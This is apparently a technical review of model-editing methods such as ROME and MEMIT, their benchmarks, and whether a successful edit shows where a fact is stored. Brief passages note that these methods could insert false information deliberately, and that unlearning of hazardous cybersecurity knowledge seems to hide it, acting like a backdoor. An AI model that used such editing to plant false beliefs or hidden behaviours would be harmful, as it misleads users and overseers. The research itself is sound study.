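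MEMIT's constraint is soft. It makes the same edit at a fraction $a$ of the strength, where $a$ minimizes the error at the new key plus the disturbance of the old ones:

$$(1 - a)^2 + 0.8a^2.$$

The best value is $a = 1/1.8 = 0.56$. All three changes are multiplied by this factor, so the leakage is smaller but is still the same share of the change at the edited key. For a single fact in a single layer, MEMIT therefore makes a weaker edit than ROME but not a more selective one.

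An editor can choose how soft the constraint is. MEMIT sets $C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$, where the average is over ordinary text. For GPT-J it uses $\lambda = 15{,}000$, which weighs the new facts against the equivalent of 15,000 ordinary keys. In Meng and colleagues' tests, raising $\lambda$ improved specificity and fluency but lowered efficacy and generalization. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the edit for a single fact approaches ROME's.

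The larger advantage of MEMIT is that it takes all the edits into account together. Suppose that, after the ROME edit above, the editor wants a change $t$ at the key $(0, 1)$. The first edit has already added $0.8r$ there, so the second one adds $t - 0.8r$ times the row vector $(0, 1)$. At the first key, the total change is now

$$r + (t - 0.8r) = 0.2r + t.$$

The second edit has replaced most of the first edit with the second subject's new information. A single edit designed for both keys could satisfy both requests exactly by adding $r - t$ to the first column of the matrix and $t$ to the second. Real keys have thousands of dimensions and usually overlap much less than these, but an editor who makes thousands of edits one at a time faces the same problem.

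Gupta and colleagues' experiments fit this account. When they restricted ROME and MEMIT to editing one fact at a time in one layer, both methods had an overall score of 92.3 on GPT-J. On Llama-2 7B, MEMIT generalized less well than ROME (92% versus 97%) but was slightly more specific (83% versus 81%), as one would expect from a weaker edit.

They also derived EMMET, a version of ROME that imposes a hard constraint on a whole batch of edits. It performed much like MEMIT with up to 10,000 edits, which they take as evidence that hard and soft constraints are equivalent in practice. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they added 0.1 to the diagonal of a matrix that EMMET inverts to keep the computation stable. The stabilized formula is algebraically the same as MEMIT's with $C_0$ multiplied by 0.1, so they were comparing two soft constraints, one somewhat harder than the other.

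### The weight edit begins as an activation edit

So far, the wanted value $v_*$ has been given. To find it, Meng and colleagues leave the weights alone and edit an activation. They run the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", replace the MLP layer's output at the last token of the tower's name with a trial vector $z$, and let the rest of the network run. Gradient descent then adjusts $z$ to make "Rome" more likely. The loss is

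$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_z(\text{Rome} \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big),$$

where $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place, $p$ is the prompt and the $x_j$ are short random texts placed before it, so that the vector works in more than one context. The second term compares predictions for the prompt $p'$, "Eiffel Tower is a", with and without $z$. It penalizes vectors that change what kind of thing the tower is.

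At this point the edit works, but only if someone inserts $z$ during each run. The formula for $\Delta$ makes the edit permanent by changing the matrix so that the layer outputs $z$ when it receives the key for the tower. Hernandez and colleagues' REMEDI also edits a hidden state at the subject, but it does not change the matrix.

The way the edit works helps explain some of its failures. Meng and colleagues compute the key by averaging over random texts that end with the subject's name, so the key contains no information about the question. The layer therefore adds the change whenever a text names the tower, whether the question is about its city, its height or its architect. Only later layers can limit the effect to the right question. A prompt that describes the tower without naming it may not produce the key, which would explain the failure with Danielle Darrieux's films.

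Edited models also mishandle negation. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, then had them complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models still answered "English". The same failure occurred across nine editing methods and four datasets, and even when the sentence used for the edit contained the "not". The usual measure of efficacy can't detect this failure because it includes no prompts for which the new answer would be wrong.

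MEMIT finds its targets in a similar way but spreads the change over several layers. Causal tracing in GPT-J pointed to MLP layers 3 to 8. For each fact, the researchers use gradient descent to search for a vector $\delta$ that produces the new answer when added to the hidden state $h$ at layer 8, again at the subject's last token. They cap the length of $\delta$ at three quarters that of $h$. The target is $z = h + \delta$.

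The program then edits the layers in order. At layer $l$, it uses MEMIT's formula with the wanted change

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{z - h}{8 - l + 1}.$$

Layer 3 should close one sixth of the gap, layer 4 one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8, which should close the rest. If every layer did this exactly, each would close an equal share. After changing each layer, the program runs the model again to measure $h$ and the keys, because the change affects the inputs to all later layers.

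This also helps to make up for the soft constraint. Suppose that each layer achieves only 0.56 of the change asked of it, as in the example, and that its contribution reaches layer 8 unaltered. The share of the original gap still left at the end is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{0.56}{6}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{0.56}{5}\right)\cdots\left(1 - \tfrac{0.56}{1}\right) \approx 0.18.$$

The six layers achieve about 82% of the change, compared with 56% for a single layer. In Meng and colleagues' tests, editing more layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity. Editing late MLP layers or attention instead worked considerably worse. Gupta and colleagues found that one layer of GPT-J was enough for batches of up to about 4,000 facts. For larger batches, spreading the edit across layers helped in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL but not in Llama-2.

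Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* that editing these layers is not enough. Causal tracing shows how a model recalls the old answer, but not what prevents it from giving the new one, which an editor needs to know. The researchers tracked both answers through LLaMA-7B for 10,000 prompts. In the low layers, the old answer rose in the ranking of possible tokens at the subject while the new one barely changed position, which supports editing there. But in the high layers, at the end of the prompt, the old answer also gained probability while the new one lost it. Their method edits both sets of layers and outperformed MEMIT on GPT-J and LLaMA-7B.

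Researchers have also applied the approach to models other than ordinary transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts MEMIT's update to models that generate text by filling in masked tokens.

### The CounterFact and zsRE tests

Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact to test their edits. It has 21,919 records, each asking for a false fact that the model initially considers unlikely. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It comes with several kinds of prompt:

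- The prompt for the edit, "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", tests efficacy: "Glasgow" should now be more probable than "Ankara".
- Two paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", measure generalization by the same comparison. Some paraphrases begin with an irrelevant sentence.
- Ten neighborhood prompts ask about other subjects for which the old answer is true, such as the Turkish Historical Society. Specificity is the share of these on which "Ankara" remains more probable than "Glasgow".
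- Open-ended prompts, such as one about the restaurants around the headquarters, produce longer texts. The fluency score measures how varied their two- and three-word sequences are. A consistency score compares their vocabulary with Wikipedia articles on subjects for which the new answer is true.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity, so a very low result on any one of them keeps the score low even if the other two are high.

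The zsRE test uses questions with true answers, such as the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service. Its standard is stricter, because the right answer has to be the model's top choice. Specificity is accuracy on a randomly chosen question, such as when a certain strike in Australia ended. Meng and colleagues point out that this measure is insensitive, because damage from an edit is most likely to show up on similar subjects. After single edits to GPT-2 XL, every method they tested scored between 23% and 25% on specificity, about the same as the unedited model.

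Later work has found more problems with both tests. Many answers are several tokens long, and testers often give the model the correct earlier tokens when they check the later ones. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) shows that every editing method scores lower when the model has to write the whole answer itself, and that scores drop most for the weaker methods.

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an unedited Llama-3-8B on 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions. The model's answer agreed with the dataset's on only about 33% of them. On the other 67%, the model still got 37.6% of the answer tokens right when given the preceding ones, because these often make the next token easy to guess. A large part of the zsRE score has nothing to do with whether an edit preserved the model's knowledge. They consider CounterFact's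 comparison of two answers too lenient, because it misses any change that doesn't make the new answer more likely than the old one. They propose comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit, which seems clearly better for measuring side effects.

### From one edit to ten thousand

For single edits on CounterFact in GPT-J, ROME reached 99.9% efficacy and 99.1% generalization, while specificity fell from 83.0% before editing to 78.9%. No other method Meng and colleagues tested did well on both generalization and specificity. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts that GPT-2 XL generated after ROME edits and after constrained fine-tuning, for 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they also tended to find it less fluent, a difference that did not appear in the automatic fluency scores.

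The main experiment on MEMIT inserted 10,000 CounterFact edits into GPT-J. MEMIT made them in one batch, while ROME made them one after another. MEND trains a second network to predict weight changes.

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) | Overall | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 | 622 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 | 294 |
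| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 | 618 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 590 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 620 |

MEMIT inserted nearly all the facts and kept the text fluent, but as a side effect, specificity fell by almost ten points. MEMIT did slightly worse in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, where its overall score was 82.0.

ROME failed completely. It scored about 50% on all three measures, which is what a model would score if it had no preference between the two answers each measure compares. The consistency score fell from 29.4 to 3.3, which also suggests that the edits had ruined the model. ROME's overall score is still more than twice that of the unedited model, because the unedited model gets low scores for not giving the false answers, and these pull down its harmonic mean. ROME had worked well for up to 10 edits but was already getting worse at 32.

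As with single edits, fine-tuning damaged the text the model generated. It had the highest efficacy in the table and reasonable generalization, but its fluency score fell by more than half, and Meng and colleagues describe its text generation as a complete failure.

After 10,000 edits from the zsRE dataset, the model edited with MEMIT answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of the paraphrases correctly, compared with 69.6% and 64.8% for fine-tuning. With ROME, the model scored 21.0% and 19.6%, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

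The CounterFact edits took MEMIT about seven and a half hours on GPT-J, compared with half an hour for fine-tuning. Six and a half of those hours went into finding the 10,000 target hidden states by gradient descent, one at a time, and less than an hour went into writing them into the weights. Most of MEMIT's computing time is therefore spent finding activation edits, and running many searches in parallel could speed up that stage.

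Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that fine-tuning is a better alternative than these results suggest, because researchers had been using it badly. Many implementations train on one fact until the model has learned it and then move on to the next, so later facts overwrite earlier ones. Yang and colleagues instead went through all the facts repeatedly in small batches, as in ordinary training, and changed only one well-chosen part of the network. After 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, the model kept its general abilities and gave the new answer 99% of the time, compared with 26% for MEMIT. The method also worked with 100,000 edits in a model with 72 billion parameters.

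These results show that fine-tuning can edit facts, but not that MEMIT is obsolete. Yang and colleagues gave MEMIT the facts in sequence, while their fine-tuning could return to earlier facts. MEMIT does much better when it also gets all the facts at once. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that batch editing still works after 10,000 edits to Llama 3, whereas sequential editing fails after about 2,000. MEMIT also generalized better than fine-tuning on CounterFact in two of Yang and colleagues' three models (48% against 33% in Llama, and 41% against 12% in Qwen2.5-7B), though they report closing this gap by training on extra text. Their diagnosis also doesn't clearly explain the broken text in the original experiment, because Meng and colleagues say they applied their fine-tuning objective only once, to all the edits.

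### Which facts the methods can change

MEMIT can also add true facts. Meng and colleagues inserted the winners of the November 2022 US congressional and governors' races into GPT-J, with 100% efficacy and 94% generalization. They also inserted the constellations of 289 stars, which raised GPT-J's accuracy on these from 53% to 86%, so the model still got some of the inserted facts wrong.

Some relations are harder to edit than others. Every method had difficulty changing the sport an athlete plays, and with MEMIT there was a tradeoff between generalization and specificity for these edits. This may be because athletes in the same sport have similar keys, which would cause the kind of leakage in the two-dimensional example.

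Edits work in only one direction because of the choice of key. To edit "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple", MEMIT changes the value for the key at "Cook". A prompt that begins "The CEO of Apple is" produces a key at "Apple", and the edit is designed to leave that key's value unchanged. Symmetric relations, such as two cities being twinned, have the same problem.

Much of what a model learns doesn't fit into triples. Meng and colleagues list spatial and temporal reasoning, mathematics, grammar and knowledge of how to do things as examples. A batch of edits also can't contain two different objects for the same subject and relation, so an editor can't use separate requests to give one person two citizenships.

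The edit can also change what kind of thing the model describes the subject as, even though the loss includes a term meant to prevent this. After ROME changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft in GPT-2 XL, one of the model's texts described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office, though another still described it as a game. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift and found that the larger GPT-J was less prone to it.

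Even after a successful edit, the model makes up details. When ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, though the edit did not mention vaccines. Meng and colleagues warn that edited models produce plausible statements like this with no basis in evidence, and that the same methods could be used to insert false information deliberately.

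## Does a successful edit show where a concept is stored?

Causal tracing suggested that the middle MLP layers store facts. Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit one of these layers in GPT-J, and the model's text then placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This success seemed to confirm that the edited layer had stored the tower's location.

A lot of research on concepts in language models relies on successful edits to show where a concept is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), two of the researchers behind concept algebra, describe the usual method in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* Researchers use a heuristic, such as the accuracy of a probe, to pick a location in the model, then edit the hidden states there. If the behavior changes as expected, they count this as evidence that the location encodes the concept.

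The trouble is that the same edit might have worked somewhere else. Two studies tested this, one on facts and one on truthfulness.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing success across layers, but they averaged both over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared the two for individual facts. If the best place to edit a fact is the place that stores it, a fact that tracing locates around layer 17 should be easier to change there than one that tracing locates elsewhere.

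"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, it added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer, and then restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers. A layer's tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that comes back, measured at the token where recovery is largest. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

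They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers separately. If $p$ is the new answer's probability before the edit and $p^*$ its probability afterwards, the edit's score is

$$\frac{p^* - p}{1 - p}.$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 therefore scores 0.5, half of the largest possible improvement.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also used regression to measure how much of the variation in edit scores they could predict.

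| Information used | Variation in edit scores explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer ROME edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. When nearly all edits succeed, there is little variation for differences between facts to explain, and most of the 94.7% must come from the failures at the last layer. But the result also held for other measures of success, including paraphrases and neighboring subjects. It held in GPT-2 XL, on zsRE questions, and when the researchers located facts by setting hidden states to zero instead of restoring them.

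### Edits that resemble tracing more closely

Perhaps the comparison was unfair to tracing. Tracing restores a true answer after noise has hidden the subject, whereas ROME inserts a false answer into a model that sees the subject clearly. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other kinds of edit. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", whose correct continuation is "Spain", these were:

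- **Tracing reversal:** make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject.
- **Fact erasure:** make "Spain" less likely.
- **Fact amplification:** make "Spain" more likely.
- **Fact forcing:** hide the subject with noise and make the model answer "Spain" anyway.

They carried out each one with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The gain was clearest when fine-tuning was used for fact forcing, a task that copies the setup of tracing almost exactly and has little practical use. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

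The failure on fact erasure is the most surprising, because deleting an old answer would seem to require knowing where it is, even if an edit could conceivably insert a new one anywhere.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add. They write in summary, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

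Suppose four layers add 2, 1.5, 1 and 0 to the log odds of "Paris" over "Rome", for a total of 4.5. Tracing would rank the layers in that order. But an edit that adds −6 at any one of them brings the total to −1.5, and the model answers "Rome". The edit works just as well at the fourth layer, which contributed nothing to the original answer.

This is more likely because ROME finds its new value by gradient descent, which does not require the old fact to be stored at the chosen layer.

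Real layers don't simply add up like this, because later layers depend on what earlier ones write. Hase and colleagues note that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it ought to matter where information enters the residual stream. They leave open why this seems to matter so little for editing.

### What tracing can still tell us

A defender of causal tracing can reply that it was never meant to rank layers for editing. It measures which hidden states carry a fact while the model runs, and the experiments above don't show that it gets this wrong. Hase and colleagues accept this. They credit tracing with revealing the role of the early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name, and ROME does work better on average when it edits at that token than at others. (They add that a comparison for individual facts would be stronger evidence here too.)

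This reply defends tracing, but it rules out using ROME's success as evidence for it. If where a model carries a fact is a separate question from where an editor can change it, a successful edit can't confirm what tracing found. Shi and colleagues' work on Llama also supports separating the two questions, since they found an obstacle to the new answer in layers that tracing the old answer had not singled out.

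The experiments cover short English prompts in models of up to 6 billion parameters. A better way of locating facts could still predict where edits work, and Hase and colleagues think interpretability research will probably help with editing eventually.

### The best possible edit at a random location

Wang and Veitch tested the inference on truthfulness, using inference-time intervention, a method Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method edits attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

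The data come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Li and colleagues' method trains a probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model writes, the method shifts each selected head's output in the direction from its average activation on false answers to its average on true ones. The size of the shift is proportional to how much the head's activations vary in that direction. The main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, since a model could avoid all falsehoods by declining to answer.

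Wang and Veitch first compared the 16 heads chosen by probes with 16 random heads, computing the vectors in the same way and repeating the random draw 16 times. Editing the heads chosen by probes worked far better ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and editing the random ones often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Most readers would take this as good evidence that the selected heads are special.

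However, the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors. At a head where the probe does badly, the vector is likely to be noisy. The random heads may have failed because their vectors were bad, so their failure doesn't show that editing those heads can't work.

A fair test gives every location the best edit possible there. To find it, Wang and Veitch borrowed an objective from alignment training, the stage in which developers train a model to prefer some answers over others. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model's probability for an answer and $\pi$ the edited model's. For a question with a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$, the gain from the edit is

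$$g = \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)},$$

and training minimizes $\left(g - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$. The edit should favor the true answer by a fixed amount and no more, which limits side effects. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target gain is 5, and with $\tau = 0.5$ it is 1.

They also had to confine the edit to chosen heads. Let $o$ be the outputs of all the heads in a layer, placed end to end, and $W$ the matrix that carries them into the residual stream. $W$ has one block $W_h$ for each head. They trained a rank-one change to $W$ that has the effect

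$$Wo \;\longrightarrow\; Wo + (a^\top o)\sum_h W_h b_h.$$

This has the same form as ROME's edit. Setting $b_h = 0$ for every head outside the chosen set restricts the edit to the chosen heads.

Without that restriction, the trained edit combined truthfulness and informativeness almost perfectly, much better than Li and colleagues' vectors had. It did about as well when confined to the 16 heads chosen by probes. Edits confined to the same random heads that had failed the first check were often just as good. Without that comparison, the result for the probe-chosen heads would have been the strongest support an edit could give for locating truthfulness in them.

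An edit to sixteen heads might have enough freedom to succeed wherever the concept is stored, so Wang and Veitch repeated the test with single heads. Of 24 heads drawn at random, 5 could each be edited alone with the same success as editing the whole model, and none of those 5 had an accurate probe.

The strength of a single-head edit can depend on the other heads in the layer, though, because the restriction to one head applies only to $b$, which determines where the edit writes, and not to $a$, which determines how strongly. Some of those other heads may carry information about truth. This makes the edits weaker evidence that any edit will work at any location. It also shows how an edit can succeed at a head that plays no part in representing the concept, as long as the edit can use information from elsewhere.

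The heads chosen by probes kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. Those heads may affect how the model ranks answers it is given rather than what it writes itself. Wang and Veitch caution that this isn't rigorous evidence of localization either.

### How much a successful edit proves

We can put a rough number on the problem using Bayes' rule. A successful edit multiplies the odds that a location stores the concept by

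$$\frac{P(\text{edit works} \mid \text{stored here})}{P(\text{edit works} \mid \text{not stored here})}.$$

The top of this fraction can't exceed 1. Taking the 24 random heads as a guide, the bottom is about 5/24, so the ratio is at most 4.8. Suppose that one of the 1,024 heads stores truthfulness and we don't know which. A successful edit at a particular head then raises the probability that it's the right one from about 0.1% to less than 0.5%. A sample of 24 is small, but even if the true ratio were twice as high, the probability would still be below 1%.

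For ROME, the ratio is even closer to 1, because edits succeeded at nearly every layer. A successful edit at layer 6 is therefore almost no evidence that layer 6 stored the fact.

Wang and Veitch's counterexample is enough to establish that a successful edit doesn't always show where a concept is stored, even though they studied only one model and one concept. They acknowledge that, read most narrowly, their result applies only to this method and this concept. Truthfulness may be unusually easy to change from many places, since it affects so many answers. But Hase and colleagues found much the same thing for single facts, which are about as specific as concepts get.

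The same reasoning applies to concept directions. When adding a vector makes a model more sycophantic, researchers conclude that the model represents sycophancy along that vector. They often support this by showing that random vectors have less effect. The 16 selected heads passed the same check, and it is weak here too because nobody has optimized the random vectors. Braun searched more thoroughly, as did Luo and colleagues, and both studies found that quite different vectors also work.

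Swapping part of a hidden state between two prompts can also mislead, though it looks like a more careful test. Wang and Veitch cite work by Makelov and colleagues showing that such a swap can change the output through a normally dormant pathway, so the edited subspace may not be the one the model ordinarily uses.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. Their title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, with the standard analysis of the time, found "activity" related to human emotions. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives. For an edit, the relevant alternative is the best edit at another location. If that edit failed, the first edit's success would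 be much stronger evidence of where the concept is stored.

### A control handle or part of the computation?

Joshi and colleagues call a steering vector that reliably shifts behavior a control handle. A successful edit can establish that a vector is a control handle, but it leaves open whether the vector also corresponds to a variable that the model computes with.

Restoring a hidden state in causal tracing can show that the state is sufficient, under those conditions, to bring back the right answer, but not that it is necessary. Suppose two paths each carry enough information to produce "Paris". Restoring either one recovers the answer, so each looks like the place that stores the fact, yet each also looks irrelevant because the answer doesn't change when only that path is removed. Either test alone can therefore mislead, and Joshi and colleagues endorse a recommendation to test in both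 directions. Even both tests can miss a backup path if researchers remove only one component at a time.

They argue that calling a component necessary is, strictly, a counterfactual claim that the model would have answered a particular prompt differently without it. To make that claim precise, researchers have to specify what stays fixed while the component is missing, including whether other parts of the network may compensate.

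Evidence for the stronger claim that a steering vector is a variable in the model's computation would include the vector continuing to work on new kinds of prompts and affecting only a limited subspace. Ideally, interventions on it would also combine with the rest of the computation as the proposed variable would. Many steering vectors don't meet all of these criteria. For example, when Hewitt added together two of the vectors he had trained, they produced a third behavior.

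In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Common verbs cause much of this problem. For example, researchers may show that changing a component changes the output, then write that the component "encodes" a concept. Many readers will take this to mean that the model uses the component for that concept.

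Whether an edit shows where a concept is stored may not matter to someone who only wants different output. Neel Nanda and others have argued for judging interpretability methods by how well they do on practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one set of prompts predicts success elsewhere only if something about the model explains it. Their point is strongest when the goal is to monitor a model or remove something from it. Wang and Veitch give the example of detecting untruthful answers by watching a small set of heads, which can't work reliably if changes in completely unrelated heads can make the model less truthful.

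### Facts spread over many neurons

The idea that an edit overrides a fact stored elsewhere fits what Shone and Dunlap found in November 2026 when they traced how models recall facts. They switched off individual MLP neurons and usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong. A fact reaches the output along several paths. The neurons on those paths generally represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still read how the model recalls it, even though it isn't stored in a single place.

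ROME edits a matrix $W$ in which each column is the vector that one neuron writes to the residual stream. The edit $W + us^\top$ adds a multiple of $u$ to every column, and the $j$-th entry of $s$ sets the multiple for neuron $j$. The edit therefore changes what a whole layer writes and leaves the weights of neurons in other layers unchanged.

In the example with four layers, all three contributions to "Paris" remain after the edit, and the model answers "Rome" only because the added −6 outweighs them. Switching off the strongest contribution would still leave 2.5 in favor of "Paris". If a reworded prompt triggers the edit at only half strength, the total is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 and the old answer returns. This may partly explain why the Danielle Darrieux edit failed when the prompt didn't name her.

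Editing one well-chosen site can therefore be enough to insert a fact, at least for prompts that trigger the edit strongly. Removing a fact is harder, because an editor has to block every path that could still produce it. In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap tested public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Where the forgetting generalized, it seemed to work like a backdoor, a behavior that certain inputs switch on. These methods retrain a model rather than edit it at one chosen site, so the result doesn't carry over directly to ROME. But it shows that a model can stop giving an answer while its weights still contain much of what it needs to produce that answer.

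## Does the model draw the consequences of an edited fact?

An edit can override a fact at one layer but leave the paths to the old answer in place. This matters most for questions that depend on the fact without asking for it directly. Suppose a model learned in training that Boris Johnson is the British prime minister, and an editor changes this to Rishi Sunak. The model's answer for the prime minister's spouse should then change from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty, and its answer for who lives at 10 Downing Street should change from Johnson to Sunak. It should still answer that Carrie Johnson is married to Boris Johnson and that London is the capital.

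Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects. Some edits have many more than others. Changing Rome's country from Italy to France should also change the Colosseum's country to France and, presumably, the language Romans speak to French. Adding a sibling for the musician Prince affects far fewer facts.

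### RippleEdits: six tests of one edit

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests facts up to two steps away from the edited one. The table shows its six kinds of test for an edit that gives Prince a brother named Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Example question | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because the relation is symmetric |
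| Composition with the new answer | What do Prince's siblings do? | Carminowe's profession now counts |
| Composition with the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe joins the list |
| Subject aliasing | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Carminowe joins the list |
| Preservation | Who else is Prince's sibling? | Tyka Nelson still is |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No change |

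The edits come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half are recent additions, and the rest are false statements about random or popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only questions for which the model already had the relevant facts, so a wrong answer is unlikely to be due to missing knowledge.

ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66% on these tests, depending on the model and the set of edits. Aliases raised these averages, because every method scored at least 87% on them. After editing with ROME, GPT-J gave the right logical conclusions 54% of the time for random subjects but only 5.5% of the time for popular ones, which have more related facts to update.

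The results for relation specificity are just as bad. After an edit, GPT-2 correctly answered questions about the subject's other properties only 34–39% of the time, although it had answered them correctly before. This fits ROME's design, in which the edited layer adds its change for every question about the subject.

When an edited model fails to draw a consequence of the new fact, it usually doesn't give the old answer either. Cohen and colleagues read 200 such failures from LLaMA 7B edited with ROME. The model gave the old answer in about a fifth of them, something like "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong or unrelated answer in the rest.

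The best results came from a much simpler method, which leaves the weights unchanged and starts the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact. On average it beat ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX and by 29 points in LLaMA. The model can attend to a sentence in the prompt at every layer, which probably makes the new fact easier to combine with others.

### MQuAKE: chains of facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used longer chains of facts. In one example, the model must name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The true answer is Emeryville, because the creator is Andrew Stanton and his employer, Pixar, is based there. The researchers edit the model so that the creator is James Watt and the University of Glasgow is headquartered in Beijing. To answer "Beijing", the model has to combine these two edited facts with one it already knew,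 that Watt's employer was the University of Glasgow.

They kept only chains in which GPT-J knew every individual fact. They asked each question in three wordings and counted the model as correct if it got any of them right. For the last column, they prompted the model to reason step by step before answering.

| Method (GPT-J) | Edited facts recalled (%) | Every fact in the chain recalled (%) | Chain question answered (%) | With reasoning (%) |
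|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The unedited model fails more than half of these questions, so even a perfect edit might be expected to score only around 40%. After editing with MEMIT, the model can output all the facts needed for 91% of the chains but answers only 7% of the questions correctly.

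The result was even starker for facts that had changed in the real world. Zhong and colleagues compared copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023 to collect updates such as new heads of government. ROME and MEMIT inserted all of these facts, but accuracy on the chain questions fell from 34.3% to 0.3%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the methods hard-code an answer into the weights instead of integrating it with the rest of the model's knowledge.

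Their alternative, MeLLo, keeps the edits as sentences in a separate memory. The model splits a question into steps and answers each one. For each answer, a search program finds the most relevant stored edit, and the model revises the answer if the two conflict. With one real update at a time, GPT-J answered 86% of the chain questions correctly this way, compared with 5% for MEMIT with step-by-step reasoning. With the updates for all 1,868 questions in memory, GPT-J's score fell to 31%, but the stronger GPT-3.5 reached 86%.

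### Why the new answer doesn't travel

A likely explanation is the order in which a transformer retrieves facts. When a prompt names Rishi Sunak, the early and middle MLP layers add facts about him, including whom he married, to the representation of his name. A question about the prime minister's spouse doesn't contain his name, so the model first has to identify the prime minister. If it does this in a later layer, the layers that would have added his wife's identity may already have run.

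An edit to the second fact in a chain faces the same difficulty. If the edited layer runs before the model has worked out that fact's subject, that layer never receives the key that triggers the edit, and the edit has no effect. Written reasoning should help, because the model writes out the subject's name and then processes it from the first layer up. This may be why ROME's score rose from 7.4% to 19.9% with reasoning.

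In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) edited the first fact in a two-step chain, using small transformers trained on an artificial network of facts, and checked whether the final answer changed to match. Counting only edits that had worked on the fact itself, the answer changed to match 0–3% of the time in ordinary transformers. It did so 71–96% of the time when the model could read from one shared memory after layers 3, 6 and 9 and the edit changed that memory.

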